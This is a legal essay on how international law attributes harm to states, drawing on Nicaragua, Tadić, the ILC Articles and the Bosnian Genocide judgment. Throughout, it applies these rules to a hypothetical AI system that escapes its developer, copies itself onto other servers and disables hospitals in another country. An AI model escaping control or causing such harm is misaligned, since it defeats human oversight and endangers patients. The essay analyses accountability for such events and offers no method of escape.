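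The United States was also responsible for its own support of the contras, even though their abuses were not its acts. The International Court of Justice (1986) held, by twelve votes to three, that arming, training and financing them broke the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. It held, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had wrongly failed to disclose where the mines were, much as Albania had in 1946. The same majority found that a CIA manual, which advised "neutralizing" judges and officials, had encouraged the contras to violate humanitarian law, but it did not attribute any resulting violations to the United States.

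A state can therefore break the law by helping a group without being responsible for everything the group does, because the rule against intervention forbids the help itself. The Court also rejected the United States' claim of collective self-defence, which raised the separate question of what counts as an armed attack.

### Tadić

Duško Tadić stood trial before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) for crimes committed in 1992 against Bosnian Muslims and Croats in the Prijedor area of Bosnia. The ICTY was a UN court that tried individuals, not states, but its judges still had to decide whether an armed group was acting for a foreign government, because some of the charges applied only in an international conflict.

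These charges alleged grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, including wilful killing and torture. The Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia on 19 May 1992. After that, the war remained international only if the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. The prosecution pointed out that Yugoslavia kept paying the Bosnian Serb army's soldiers and that the two armies had identical structures and ranks. The trial judges applied the effective control test and did not convict Tadić of grave breaches.

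The prosecution argued that the rules on when a state is responsible for a group's acts had no bearing on the defendant's guilt. Accepting this argument would have let the appeal judges avoid a clash with the ICJ, but the ICTY (1999) rejected it, reasoning that both kinds of case depend on whether people without official status acted for a state, and that the conditions must logically be the same. The judges accepted that the ICJ was answering the same question but found its answer unpersuasive.

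#### Two criticisms of Nicaragua

The tribunal's first criticism was based on the purpose of attribution, which is to stop states from using private people for work that officials may not do and then disowning them when they break the law. It saw no reason to require such strict proof in every case, and thought the necessary degree of control should vary with the facts.

Its second criticism, which it called decisive, was that courts had in practice used a looser standard for military and paramilitary groups. In the Yeager case, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their home and took their money at the airport, without asking whether anyone had given specific instructions. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for acts by the authorities in northern Cyprus because it had "effective overall control"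 there. A German court relied on the fact that Yugoslavia had financed, organised and equipped Bosnian Serb forces.

Some of these precedents support the tribunal's view less strongly than it suggested. The guards at Tehran airport were doing the work of customs and immigration officers, so Iran was letting them act as its officials on its own territory. The tribunal acknowledged that the Cyprus case concerned control over a local administration, not over armed forces abroad. The German case is much closer to Tadić's, but it arose from the same war. The argument from purpose seems stronger, because a government that builds and directs an army could otherwise avoid responsibility by leaving the details to its commanders.

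#### The overall control test and its limit

Under the tribunal's test, an organised group's acts are attributed to a state if the state has *overall control* of the group as a whole. The state must coordinate the group's military activity or help with its general planning, and supplying money and equipment alone is not enough. The state need not have ordered, or even wanted, any particular act.

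The test covers only organised groups with a hierarchy. The ICTY reasoned that members of such a group normally follow its chain of command and rules instead of acting on their own. On that reasoning, a state with enough influence over the group as a whole is responsible for whatever its members do, much as it is for the acts of its own soldiers. The judges cited a 1926 decision that held Mexico responsible for soldiers who disobeyed orders to protect some Americans and joined the mob that killed them.

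A lone individual or a loose crowd has no such structure, so a state's general authority over them does little to explain why they did a particular thing. The tribunal kept a strict rule for them, under which the state must have given specific instructions for the unlawful act or publicly approved it afterwards. The ICJ gave later approval less effect in Tehran Hostages, where praise on the evening of the attack did not make the attack an act of Iran. The tribunal added that a state is also responsible for a private person it gives a lawful task. For example, it is responsible if a detective it hires to guard a diplomat mistreats the diplomat instead.

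The tribunal found that the conflict had been international throughout. As the ICTY's *Tadic Case* (1999) reports, the tribunal convicted Tadić on nine further counts, seven of them for grave breaches. The looser test might also have changed the outcome in Nicaragua, since the United States financed the FDN, an organised force, and helped plan its operations. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the ICJ answered the criticism and kept its own test.

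| Ground for attribution | What the state must control | How closely | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective control (ICJ, 1986) | The operation in which the group broke the law | It must direct that operation; influence over the group is not enough | Instructions or supervision for that operation |
| Overall control (ICTY, 1999) | An organised group as a whole | It must help to coordinate or plan the group's activity, beyond funding and equipping it | Joint planning and command links, as well as money and equipment |
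| Approval (ICJ, 1980) | Nothing beforehand | Its leaders must endorse the conduct and decide to continue it | Decrees, official statements, a refusal to end the situation |

In the hospital example, State C would need different facts about the firm under each test. To show effective control, it would need evidence that State A's officials directed the operation that disabled the hospitals, for instance by choosing the targets. Public funding or a government contract would not be enough. To show overall control, it would need evidence that officials helped to plan the firm's work as a whole, and it would have to persuade a court that a test made for armed groups also fits a company. To show approval, it would look to what A's leaders did after the escape, such as keeping the system running to extract concessions from C. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons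 as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that a system's autonomy does not alter the control analysis, which does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the act. But they are writing about weapons that states deploy. An escape makes effective control much harder to prove, because by then nobody may be directing the operation. Overall control would suit C better, since it covers acts that nobody ordered, but few governments are likely to run a private AI firm as closely as that test requires.

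## The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility applied to an AI developer

Two years after the Tadić appeal, the International Law Commission completed the ILC Articles. Articles 4 to 11 list the situations in which conduct counts as a state's own. Unless a state has given a special undertaking or guarantee, it is not responsible for conduct that falls outside all of them. State C must therefore show that one of these articles covers the conduct of the firm, or of someone connected with it, before it can say that State A disabled the hospitals. Articles 6, 9 and 10 will rarely matter to an AI developer because they deal with officials on loan to another government, people who step in when a government collapses, and successful rebels.

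### Article 4: armies, ministries and state laboratories

Under Article 4, the conduct of every state organ is an act of the state, whether the organ passes laws or buys office software, and whether the official is a minister or a clerk.

Suppose A's army had trained the hospital system and run it on army machines. C would not have to prove that anyone ordered an attack. The soldiers and engineers who built, tested and ran the system would have done so as part of the army, so all their work would be A's conduct. Nayak and colleagues reach the same result for cyber weapons, because Article 4 depends on whose organ fielded the system, not on what carried out each step. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) adds that lawyers who rely on Article 8 in such a case make it harder than necessary, since they then have to prove control over the operation.

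A state laboratory would normally be treated the same way, even if it had its own legal personality and accounts. The Commission did not accept that a government could avoid responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal entities. National law is the starting point for determining a laboratory's status, but it is not conclusive. Police, for example, are state organs even in countries that treat them as independent of the executive. A publicly funded university is a harder case, and C would have to examine its powers and its relations with other public bodies.

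C would still have to prove whose system it was. Malik and colleagues cite the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, for the point that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that government. This caution is relevant to AI systems that can copy themselves, because if the firm's system copied itself onto the servers of A's tax office and attacked the hospitals from there, the tax office would be another victim.

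Armies also buy models from private firms, in which case it matters which copy escaped. If the army's licensed copy escaped from an army network, Article 4 would cover the army's decision to run it and how the army ran it. The army would have had no part in the escape of an identical copy from the firm's own research cluster.

### Article 5: private firms with public powers

Article 5 applies to a body that is not part of the state but is "empowered by the law of that State to exercise elements of the governmental authority", and only while it is using that authority. It can cover private prison guards when they detain and discipline inmates, and airlines when they carry out immigration checks. The International Law Commission illustrated the limit with a railway company that has police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets or buys carriages.

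C would not have to show that A controlled the firm. A body can fall under Article 5 even if it has full discretion over what it does and the state owns none of it. Whether the article applies depends on the content of the body's powers, how the law confers them, what they are for and how far the body must account to the government for using them.

Suppose a statute in A gives the firm the power to decide which travellers may enter the country, and the firm uses an AI system to do it. A wrongful refusal at the border would be A's act. But if the firm's research system disabled the hospitals, Article 5 would not make that A's act, just as it does not cover the railway's ticket sales. Article 5 would help C only if the border system caused the damage while doing border work, for instance by crashing the hospitals' computers while searching patient records in C to check a traveller's identity.

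Most work that AI firms do for governments is ordinary contracting, which does not bring the firm under Article 5. When a health ministry pays a firm to run its appointment system, or an intelligence agency buys a model to translate intercepted messages, the firm supplies a tool and the government body keeps its powers. A licence to train large models does not bring a firm under Article 5 either. The Commission called the article's category narrow and required a law that specifically authorises the conduct as an exercise of public authority. Permission under a general scheme of regulation is not enough.

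If A's law authorised the firm to break into foreign networks and collect intelligence for the government, the firm would be doing work that states normally reserve for their own agencies. If the system went out of control during that work, C would have a strong argument under Article 5. A would probably reply that the firm was merely a contractor, so much would depend on whether the firm's power came from a statute or only from a purchase contract.

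### Article 7: orders that officials ignore

Under Article 7, what a state organ or Article 5 body does in an official capacity is the state's conduct "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to a barracks and shot him. The French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that Mexico had given them. Spain's government had explained in 1898 that such a rule was needed because in most cases nobody could prove in practice whether an agent had been following orders.

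The rule does not cover acts that an official commits as a private person. In the Mallén case, another claims commission considered two acts by the same official. It attributed one to the state because he had committed it in his official capacity, although he had abused his position. It did not attribute the other, which he had committed as a private person.

If A's generals had ordered the army laboratory to keep its system off the internet, and a technician connected it anyway to download some software, the connection would still be A's act under Article 7. A more likely failure is that the system acts contrary to its instructions even though everyone involved followed orders. Article 7 covers organs, persons and entities that exceed their authority, so it does not quite fit that case. But C hardly needs Article 7 to establish attribution, because the people who decided to run the system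 were acting for A. A would do better to argue that it did not breach its obligation. The International Law Commission accepted that ignored instructions may be relevant to breach, even though they do not undo attribution.

A treaty clause that Nayak and colleagues propose might give C less than the Articles do. It would make a state responsible for harm that its autonomous cyber system causes within the parameters of its authorisation. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that its control of the system met a minimum score and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters. An AI system's escape is almost by definition such an action. Under Articles 4 and 7, a good control score would not affect attribution.

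Article 7 does not cover an ordinary private firm, because it only preserves an attribution that already exists for a state organ or a body with public powers. Suppose A's licence forbade the firm to connect the system to outside networks, and the firm did so. The licence did not make the firm A's delegate, so C could not rely on Article 7 by arguing that the firm had exceeded its mandate. The breach would be relevant to C's other claim, about what A's regulators knew and whether they enforced the licence's conditions.

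### Article 8: instructions, direction and control

A private firm can still act for a state if it is "in fact" following the state's instructions, or if the state directs or controls what it does. The firm's work need not be governmental, and the words "in fact" mean that C can look past the contract to what happened. If A's intelligence service told the firm to disable C's hospitals and the firm did it, A would be responsible for the attack.

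Cases short of that are harder. The International Law Commission said the instructions, direction or control must relate to the wrongful conduct itself. On control, it followed the ICJ's effective control test from Nicaragua. It distinguished Tadić as a case about individual criminal responsibility and the rules of armed conflict. But it also said the degree of control must be assessed case by case, so C has some room to argue that less control is enough.

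#### When the system goes beyond its task

Two passages in the Commission's commentary support different conclusions about an escaped system. The first rules out attribution for conduct that was only "incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation and had escaped the state's direction or control. The second still allows attribution for acts under a state's effective control, even if the people committing them ignored particular instructions. It also suggests asking whether unauthorised conduct was "really incidental to the mission" or clearly went beyond it. A finding that the harm was incidental to the operation therefore counts against C under the first passage and for C under the second.

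Suppose A's agency hires the firm to spy on C's defence ministry, and agency officers choose the targets and supervise the system each day. During one session, the system spreads from the ministry to a military hospital on the same network and disables it. C can argue that the damage happened in an operation under A's effective control, so it does not matter whether that step was forbidden. Suppose instead that the officers lose contact with the system, and a week later it attacks civilian hospitals that had nothing to do with the task. A will argue that this conduct had escaped its control. That argument is fairly strong in the second case and weak in the first, but many cases would fall between the two.

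The outcome also depends on whether A's original instructions were lawful. A state that gives lawful instructions to a private firm does not generally assume the risk that the firm will carry them out unlawfully. If A hired the firm to test the security of A's own hospitals and the system entered C's, that principle would protect A. It would protect an agency much less if the agency had sent the system into C's networks.

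#### Money, contracts, licences and orders to build

Under the Nicaragua judgment, a research grant or a subsidised data centre would not make A responsible for the firm's experiments. A contract adds little, because although signing it and any later breach by A are acts of A, the firm's performance of the contract remains the firm's own conduct unless A directs the conduct that does the harm. A licence is even weaker evidence of direction, because it permits the firm to act but does not instruct it to.

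Attribution is harder when a state orders a firm only to build a capability. Suppose A's defence ministry orders the firm to develop a system that can shut down hospital networks, and the system escapes during a test and shuts down C's. The ministry's order is A's own act under Article 4. The building and testing may also be A's conduct under Article 8, since the firm did both on A's instructions. But nobody told the firm to attack C, and A will argue the escape went beyond what it ordered.

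C's best reply is that A ordered a system capable of exactly this harm, and that the order included dangerous tests. The argument is stronger if the ministry also set the test conditions or told the firm to remove a shutdown mechanism. It probably still doesn't prove that A directed an operation against the hospitals. C might do better to argue that the order was itself careless conduct by A, since an official who commissions such a system can hardly claim not to have known what it could do.

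### Requests and pressure from the US government

Governments can also influence a firm without giving it an order. In late 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, reportedly asked AI companies to stop their cryptography research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that at least three companies had told the agency they were progressing faster than they expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, but that it is unclear whether all of them paused. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused.

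The companies' own account is more reserved. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, promptly told the government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not mention a pause and defended this kind of testing as a way to give defenders time.

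If the NSA made the request, the request was an act of the United States, because the NSA is a state organ. The International Law Commission, citing a 1988 trade dispute over Japanese semiconductors, likewise treated "administrative guidance" to private companies as the state's conduct, whether or not it breaches an obligation. What the companies do afterwards is not necessarily the state's conduct.

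Under Article 8, C would have to identify what the firm did at the government's request. If the firm stopped its research because the NSA asked it to, that would not obviously injure anyone abroad. If it continued and one of its cryptography models escaped, it would have been acting against the request. The government would not have directed the harm in either case.

A request can probably amount to an instruction. The Commission looked for a real link between the state and the conduct, not a legally binding command, and a company that depends on government contracts may find a polite request hard to refuse. Suppose an agency asks a firm to try its new model on a foreign hospital network, and the firm does so because it was asked. The lack of a signed order would not relieve the government of responsibility. C would have to prove that the firm acted because of the request, which can be difficult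 if the firm had its own reasons to do the same thing.

The reported terms of future research matter more than the pause. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Coordination could mean that the team tells the NSA what it finds, or that NSA officers choose which codes the model attacks and supervise each run. The first would give the government knowledge of the findings, whereas the second could make a run the government's own operation under Article 8. It is unclear from the public reports which the agency had in mind.

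Other proposed rules would involve less state direction of the firms. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work and a right for itself to see significant findings first. A clearance would not satisfy Article 5, because it lets a researcher handle secrets but gives her no governmental authority. The right to see findings first would make it harder for the government to deny that it knew about them.

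VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. But a state that can block a model does not thereby direct everything the permitted models do, just as the power to cut off the contras' funding did not amount to control of the contras. If officials reviewed a model, saw signs that it might escape and still let the firm release it, C could argue that the state itself failed in its review.

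American officials describe the relationship as cooperation. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that the companies had committed in a "White House Accord" to act responsibly. The government can hold the companies to such a commitment, but the commitment is not an instruction to carry out any particular operation.

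Anthropic's refusal to give way in its dispute with the Pentagon is evidence of its independence from the American state. The company sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The designation is an act of the United States under Article 4, but it does not make Anthropic's conduct attributable to the United States.

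A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument could help the United States if another country tried to attribute an escaped Claude model to it, because the argument places influence over the models with the company. If a firm instead gave in to such pressure and removed a safeguard because the Pentagon insisted, the removal would be on the state's instructions, although C would still have to connect it to the damage.

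### A developer that the state owns

Owning a company gives a government more leverage than making a request does, but the International Law Commission still treated a state-owned company as separate from the state by default, even if the state had created it by a special law. C would have to show that the company was using public powers, that the state had used its shares to bring about the particular result, or that the company was merely a device for fraud or evasion.

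The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal applied this approach to Iran's national oil company, which had seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state because it found that the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. Rezaei and Fazaeli (2025), in *The Standard of State Control in Attributing the Conduct of Non-State Actors*, conclude from the tribunal's practice that it required effective control and a causal link to the violation. If they are right, Yeager, the tribunal's airport case, is a weaker precedent for the looser test in Tadić.

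If A owned every share in the firm and the system escaped by accident, C would have to prove the same things against A as if the firm were private. C would be more likely to find evidence, though, because ministers may appoint the directors, and officials may sit on the board and read the incident reports. If the board minutes showed that A, as owner, had demanded an attack on C's networks, C could establish direction. If they showed only that an official had heard about an earlier escape and done nothing, C could use them to prove A's knowledge in a claim that A failed to prevent the harm.

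The same rule applies to State B if it owns the data centre. A state-owned company that rents out machines is doing ordinary business, and what its customers' programs do is not an act of B just because B owns the company.

### Article 11: a state that adopts the escaped system

Under Article 11, the system's later conduct can be attributed to a state that had no part in the escape if, and to the extent that, the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question ...". The state must do both clearly, in words or by its behaviour. The International Law Commission drew on the ICJ's Tehran embassy judgment. It warned that verbal approval is not generally enough, since governments often endorse things without meaning to take responsibility for them.

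Article 11 does not strictly require approval either. A government can accept responsibility for conduct that it tried to prevent and regrets. If A's prime minister told C that A regarded the hospital failures as its own act and would answer for them, Article 11 could apply even though A had spent the night trying to stop the system. An offer of engineers and money without such acceptance would not be enough, because it would show only sympathy or prudence.

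The hard cases involve a government that says nothing and benefits from the intrusion. Suppose A's intelligence service discovers the system inside C's hospitals, leaves it there and starts collecting the patient data it sends out. The collection is an act of A under Article 4, because the service is an organ of A. It is less certain that A has also adopted the intrusion under Article 11, because secretly exploiting it does not look much like clearly acknowledging it. C would argue that A's conduct shows adoption. If A's officers began sending commands to the system, C could rely on their conduct from then on and would not need Article 11.

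Protecting the system could have the same effect. If the firm is ready to switch it off and A's officials order the firm to leave it running, the order is A's own act, and the firm's compliance falls under Article 8 because the firm is acting on A's instructions. Server State B could do something similar by seizing the rented machines and continuing to run the program for its own use. A regulator that merely takes two days to find the right engineer has not adopted the system's conduct, although the delay may breach a duty to prevent harm.

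The Commission suggested that when it is unclear under Article 8 whether a state directed conduct, the state's later adoption of that conduct may resolve the doubt. The capture of Adolf Eichmann in 1960 is an example. A group of Israelis seized him in Buenos Aires, held him in a private house and flew him to Israel for trial. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called the captors a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that the government was involved.

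Whether adoption covers conduct that came before it is not settled. The question made no difference in the Tehran case, because Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The International Law Commission saw good reason to give a clear and unqualified adoption retroactive effect. It cited an arbitration in which Greece was held responsible for a breach of a lighthouse concession that Crete had begun before it became part of Greece. If the hospitals failed on Monday and A adopted the system's conduct on Friday, C would want A held responsible for the whole week. A could try to adopt only part of the system's conduct, which a state is allowed to do.

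Even if A fully adopted the conduct as its own, C would have to prove that A breached an international obligation, though the firm need not have broken any rule of international law when it lost control of the system.

The table below applies the five articles to State A. A "no" means only that the harm is not State A's own act. C may still have a claim that State A failed to prevent it.

| Fact pattern | Article | Is the harm A's own act? | What could change the answer |
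|---|---|---|---|
| A's army runs a system, which escapes | 4 | Yes | Proof that the system belonged to someone else |
| A technician in a state laboratory connects the system against orders | 4 and 7 | Yes | Proof that the technician acted purely as a private person |
| A firm with statutory border powers causes harm while using them | 5, and 7 if it exceeds them | Yes | A contract that left the powers with officials |
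| The same firm's research system escapes | 5 | No | A link between the research and the border powers |
| A funds, licenses or buys from the firm | 8 | No | Proof that officials directed the harmful operation |
| A orders the firm to build an attack system, which escapes in testing | 8 | Probably not, but the order is A's act | Officials chose the real targets or supervised the run |
| Officials supervise the firm's attack, and the system exceeds its limits | 8 | Probably | A long loss of contact, or harm unrelated to the task |
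| A asks the firm to pause research, and a system escapes anyway | 8 | No | A further request that the firm carry out the harmful act |
| A owns the firm, and its system escapes by accident | 8 | No | A used its ownership to bring about the harm |
| A praises what the escaped system did | 11 | No | A clear statement that A accepts the conduct as its own |
| A orders the firm to leave the escaped system running | 4 and 8; possibly 11 | Yes, for harm from the order onwards | A full adoption, which might reach back to earlier harm |

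## The Bosnian Genocide judgment of 2007: control and the duty to prevent

Eight years after the Tadić appeal, the International Court of Justice (2007) ruled on the conduct of the same Bosnian Serb army in Bosnia's lawsuit against Serbia. It held that the army's massacre at Srebrenica was not Serbia's own act, but that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent it. If State C sues the home country of a private AI firm, it can probably expect at best a similar ruling that the country failed to prevent the harm but did not itself commit it.

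### Serbia, the Bosnian Serb army and Srebrenica

Bosnia and Herzegovina filed the case in March 1993, during the war. As Morgan-Foster and Savoie note in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (2007), no country had sued another under the Genocide Convention before. The Court had jurisdiction only under the convention, so it could rule on genocide but not on war crimes. By 2007 Serbia was the only defendant, because Montenegro had left their common state the year before.

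In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army took the enclave of Srebrenica in eastern Bosnia and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims. The Court found that, shortly before the killing began, members of the army's main staff had decided to kill the community's adult men, and that most of the killing took place between 13 and 16 July. It found no genocide anywhere else in Bosnia, because Bosnia had not proved that the killers elsewhere intended to destroy a group.

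Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serbs for years with money, equipment and political backing. It paid the salaries of some of their officers, and an office in Belgrade handled the 1994 promotion of their commander, Ratko Mladić. The Court accepted that the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most important operations without this help, and had little doubt that the killers at Srebrenica used some of the resources Serbia had supplied. But by the summer of 1995 the ties had loosened somewhat, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders disagreed over strategy.

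### Why the massacre was not Serbia's own act

Bosnia argued that Mladić and his officers were Serbian officials because Belgrade paid them. The Court disagreed. The president of the Bosnian Serb republic had appointed the officers to their commands, and without evidence to the contrary the Court assumed their orders came from that republic or its army.

#### Complete dependence

A group can count as a state organ, known as a *de facto organ*, even if the state's own law does not make it one. This rule prevents a state from avoiding responsibility by working through people whose independence is fictitious. Under the International Court of Justice's test, the group must act in "complete dependence" on the state, as a mere instrument of it. The Court said such cases must be exceptional, since they require proof of a particularly great degree of control. If a claimant proves complete dependence,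 everything the group does in that role is the state's conduct, and the claimant does not have to show that the state ordered a particular act.

The Bosnian Serbs did not meet this test. Their disagreements with Belgrade over strategy showed that they had limited but real independence, and the Court held that Belgrade's support, though indispensable, did not make them totally dependent.

Proving complete dependence would help State C a great deal, because A would then be responsible even for the firm's accidents. If A's intelligence service had set up the firm as a front, funded it entirely and chosen all its work, the engineers' mistakes would be A's conduct, just as they would be in an army laboratory. But a firm with its own investors and customers is more independent than the Bosnian Serb army was. A company that sues its own country's defence ministry, as Anthropic has done, is far from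 a mere instrument of the state.

#### Effective control, operation by operation

The Court then asked whether Serbia had directed or controlled the massacre itself. It kept the effective control test from Nicaragua and said the claimant must prove instructions or control for each operation in which the violations occurred. Bosnia had argued that genocide consists of many acts over a long period, so the Court should consider Serbia's control over the campaign as a whole. The Court rejected this argument because the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless a special rule clearly says so.

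The Court also rejected the overall control test that the ICTY had used in Tadić. It said the ICTY tried individuals and had not needed to decide when a state is responsible. How involved a state must be for a war to count as international is a separate question from how involved it must be to be responsible for a particular act in that war. The Court's main concern was that overall control would make states responsible for people who were not acting on their behalf. It said the test stretched the necessary connection between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point", but left open whether the test was suitable for deciding whether a war is international.

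The Court found that the Bosnian Serb army's main staff decided on the killings without instructions from Serbia or effective control by it. A Dutch research institute had concluded in 2002 that Belgrade knew of the planned attack on Srebrenica, but found nothing to suggest that Yugoslav personnel helped prepare the executions. The CIA had seen signs that Yugoslav forces might have joined the battle, but no similar evidence about the massacres.

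Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), he thought overall control was enough where a state and an armed group shared an ethnicity and a criminal purpose. A and a commercial developer would seldom share any purpose of harming State C, so this argument matters less to C than his criticism of how the Court handled evidence. He thought the Court should have sought the papers of Serbia's defence council, and that Serbia's refusal to disclose documents should have made the Court readier to rely on inference. A's contracts with an AI firm may also be secret, and C cannot prove instructions for a particular operation from documents it has never seen.

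The rules of attribution are the same for every kind of wrong, so this part of the judgment applies directly to AI. C could not combine ten smaller incidents to make up for missing evidence about the run that reached the hospitals.

A's subsidies to the firm would not help C's case much either. The Court treated complicity in genocide as similar to the general rule against aiding a wrongful act in Article 16 of the ILC Articles, but that rule covers only help that one state gives another. The Court also declined to decide whether the attribution articles other than 4 and 8 were customary law. If C relied on Article 5, which covers firms with public powers, A could make C prove that the article binds A.

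### What the duty to prevent requires

The International Court of Justice ruled on the duty to prevent only because it had rejected attribution. If it had attributed the genocide to Serbia, it would not have needed to decide whether Serbia failed to prevent it, since a state that takes part in a genocide has not prevented it. C could likewise argue attribution first and failure to prevent in the alternative.

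#### Effort, influence and knowledge

The Genocide Convention requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but does not require it to succeed. A state breaches this duty if it manifestly fails to take measures that were within its power and might have helped. Lawyers call such a duty an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result. The Court called the standard due diligence and said that it depends on the facts of each case.

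How much a state must do depends first on its capacity to influence the people who may commit the crime. The Court mentioned the state's distance from the events, the strength of its political and other links with the main actors, and the limits international law places on its actions. It did not require control of territory. Serbia had a duty because of its influence over the army at Srebrenica, even though Srebrenica was in another country, whereas Albania had a duty to warn because the mines lay in its own waters.

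The duty to act begins at the instant when the state learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk of genocide. Constructive knowledge is therefore enough to trigger the duty to prevent genocide, and the state does not need to be certain. Corfu Channel had left open whether constructive knowledge was enough. Complicity requires much fuller knowledge. The Court found by eleven votes to four that Serbia was not complicit, because Bosnia had not conclusively shown that Belgrade knew of the plan to kill the men when it was supplying aid.

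A state can breach the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide, or one of the related acts that the convention forbids, actually takes place. Ignoring a serious risk is not a breach by itself. If the same rule applied to AI, State A would not have breached a duty of this kind by ignoring a dangerous system that never did any damage, however reckless its officials had been.

#### Why Serbia was in breach

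The Court treated evidence that had not proved control as proof of influence. On 14 July 1995, while the killing was under way, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, met President Slobodan Milošević near Belgrade and pressed him to get aid workers and the Red Cross into the area. Milošević said he did not control the matter. But when Mladić joined the meeting and resisted some of the terms, Milošević intervened and apparently helped to produce an agreement in principle. The Court found that no other party to the convention had comparable influence over the Bosnian Serbs.

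The Court also found that Serbia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once the army had decided to occupy the enclave. They knew how deeply the two communities there hated each other, and Bildt had told Milošević of his concern. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević had told him about Mladić, "I warned him not to do this, but he didn't listen to me." Milošević denied saying it. The Court nevertheless cited his observations to Mladić as evidence that the dangers were known, and did not count them as an attempt to prevent the massacre. A regulator in State A who only telephoned the firm to express concern might be in a similar position.

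Serbia also had an obligation that few states would have. In 1993 the Court had issued interim orders in the same case that required Serbia to ensure that armed groups under its influence did not commit genocide. If C had a case before the Court when the first hospital failed, C could ask for a similar order, and A would find it very hard to claim later that it had not known of the danger.

Serbia argued that it had been powerless. The Court answered that this was hardly consistent with Serbia's known influence, and that Serbia had not shown that it took any initiative. Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbian pressure would have worked. The Court thought this would usually be difficult to prove, and noted that several states acting together might succeed where one would fail. By twelve votes to three, it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide.

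### Why Bosnia received no compensation

Serbia breached its duty to prevent genocide regardless of whether its pressure would have worked, but the claim for compensation depended on that question. The International Court of Justice required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure and the suffering at Srebrenica, which it could find only if it could conclude with enough certainty that the genocide would in fact have been averted had Serbia done its duty. Because this had not been shown, the Court decided by thirteen votes to two that a formal declaration of Serbia's breach was appropriate reparation and that compensation was not.

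In the Corfu Channel case, by contrast, the Court had ordered Albania to pay the whole cost of the explosions, although Albania too was responsible only for failing to act. The outcomes probably differed because a signal from the shore would very likely have stopped the four British ships, whereas nobody could say whether Mladić would have obeyed Belgrade.

The Court's test disadvantages victims and favours a state that did nothing, because inaction leaves no record of what pressure might have achieved. The law has not become much clearer since. In *Heterogeneous Non-State Actors, Incoherent Causal Inquiries and Vague Obligations*, which closes a symposium on state responsibility, Friškovec (2026) reports that several contributors were still concerned about how vague the role of causation is.

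The Court ruled on both questions again on 19 November 2026, in The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. This time it found that the state itself had committed genocide, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) describes as a first. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, reports that the Court also found that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain civilians who joined its forces' attacks. The judges split nine to six on both findings. The Court ordered compensation and left the amount to a later phase, according to *ICJ*, a page by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar.

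That order only weakly supports a claim like C's. Myanmar's own forces did much of the killing, so the order does not show that the Court would now award money solely for a failure to prevent.

### Influence and knowledge when the danger is an AI system

State A could hardly deny that it has influence over the firm. Belgrade could threaten to cut off Mladić's money, but he commanded an army in another country. A can send inspectors to the firm, suspend its licence, obtain a court order or have the police switch off any machines on A's territory. If A says that its statutes give officials no such powers, C can reply that the Court mentioned only the limits set by international law, and that Britain's argument that its own laws were inadequate failed in 1872.

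International law limits what A can do about the machines in State B, so A would not be at fault for failing to switch them off itself. It could still order the firm to stop the program remotely and ask B to cut the power. The Court accepted that states' combined efforts may achieve what one state cannot, so neither A nor B would have a good defence in saying that the other should have acted.

A has less influence once the system has escaped. The Court was considering influence over people, but the escaped program no longer takes instructions from anyone. A can then act only through those who can still help, such as the engineers who know how the system works and the companies whose accounts it is using. Most of what A could reasonably do would therefore have to happen before the escape.

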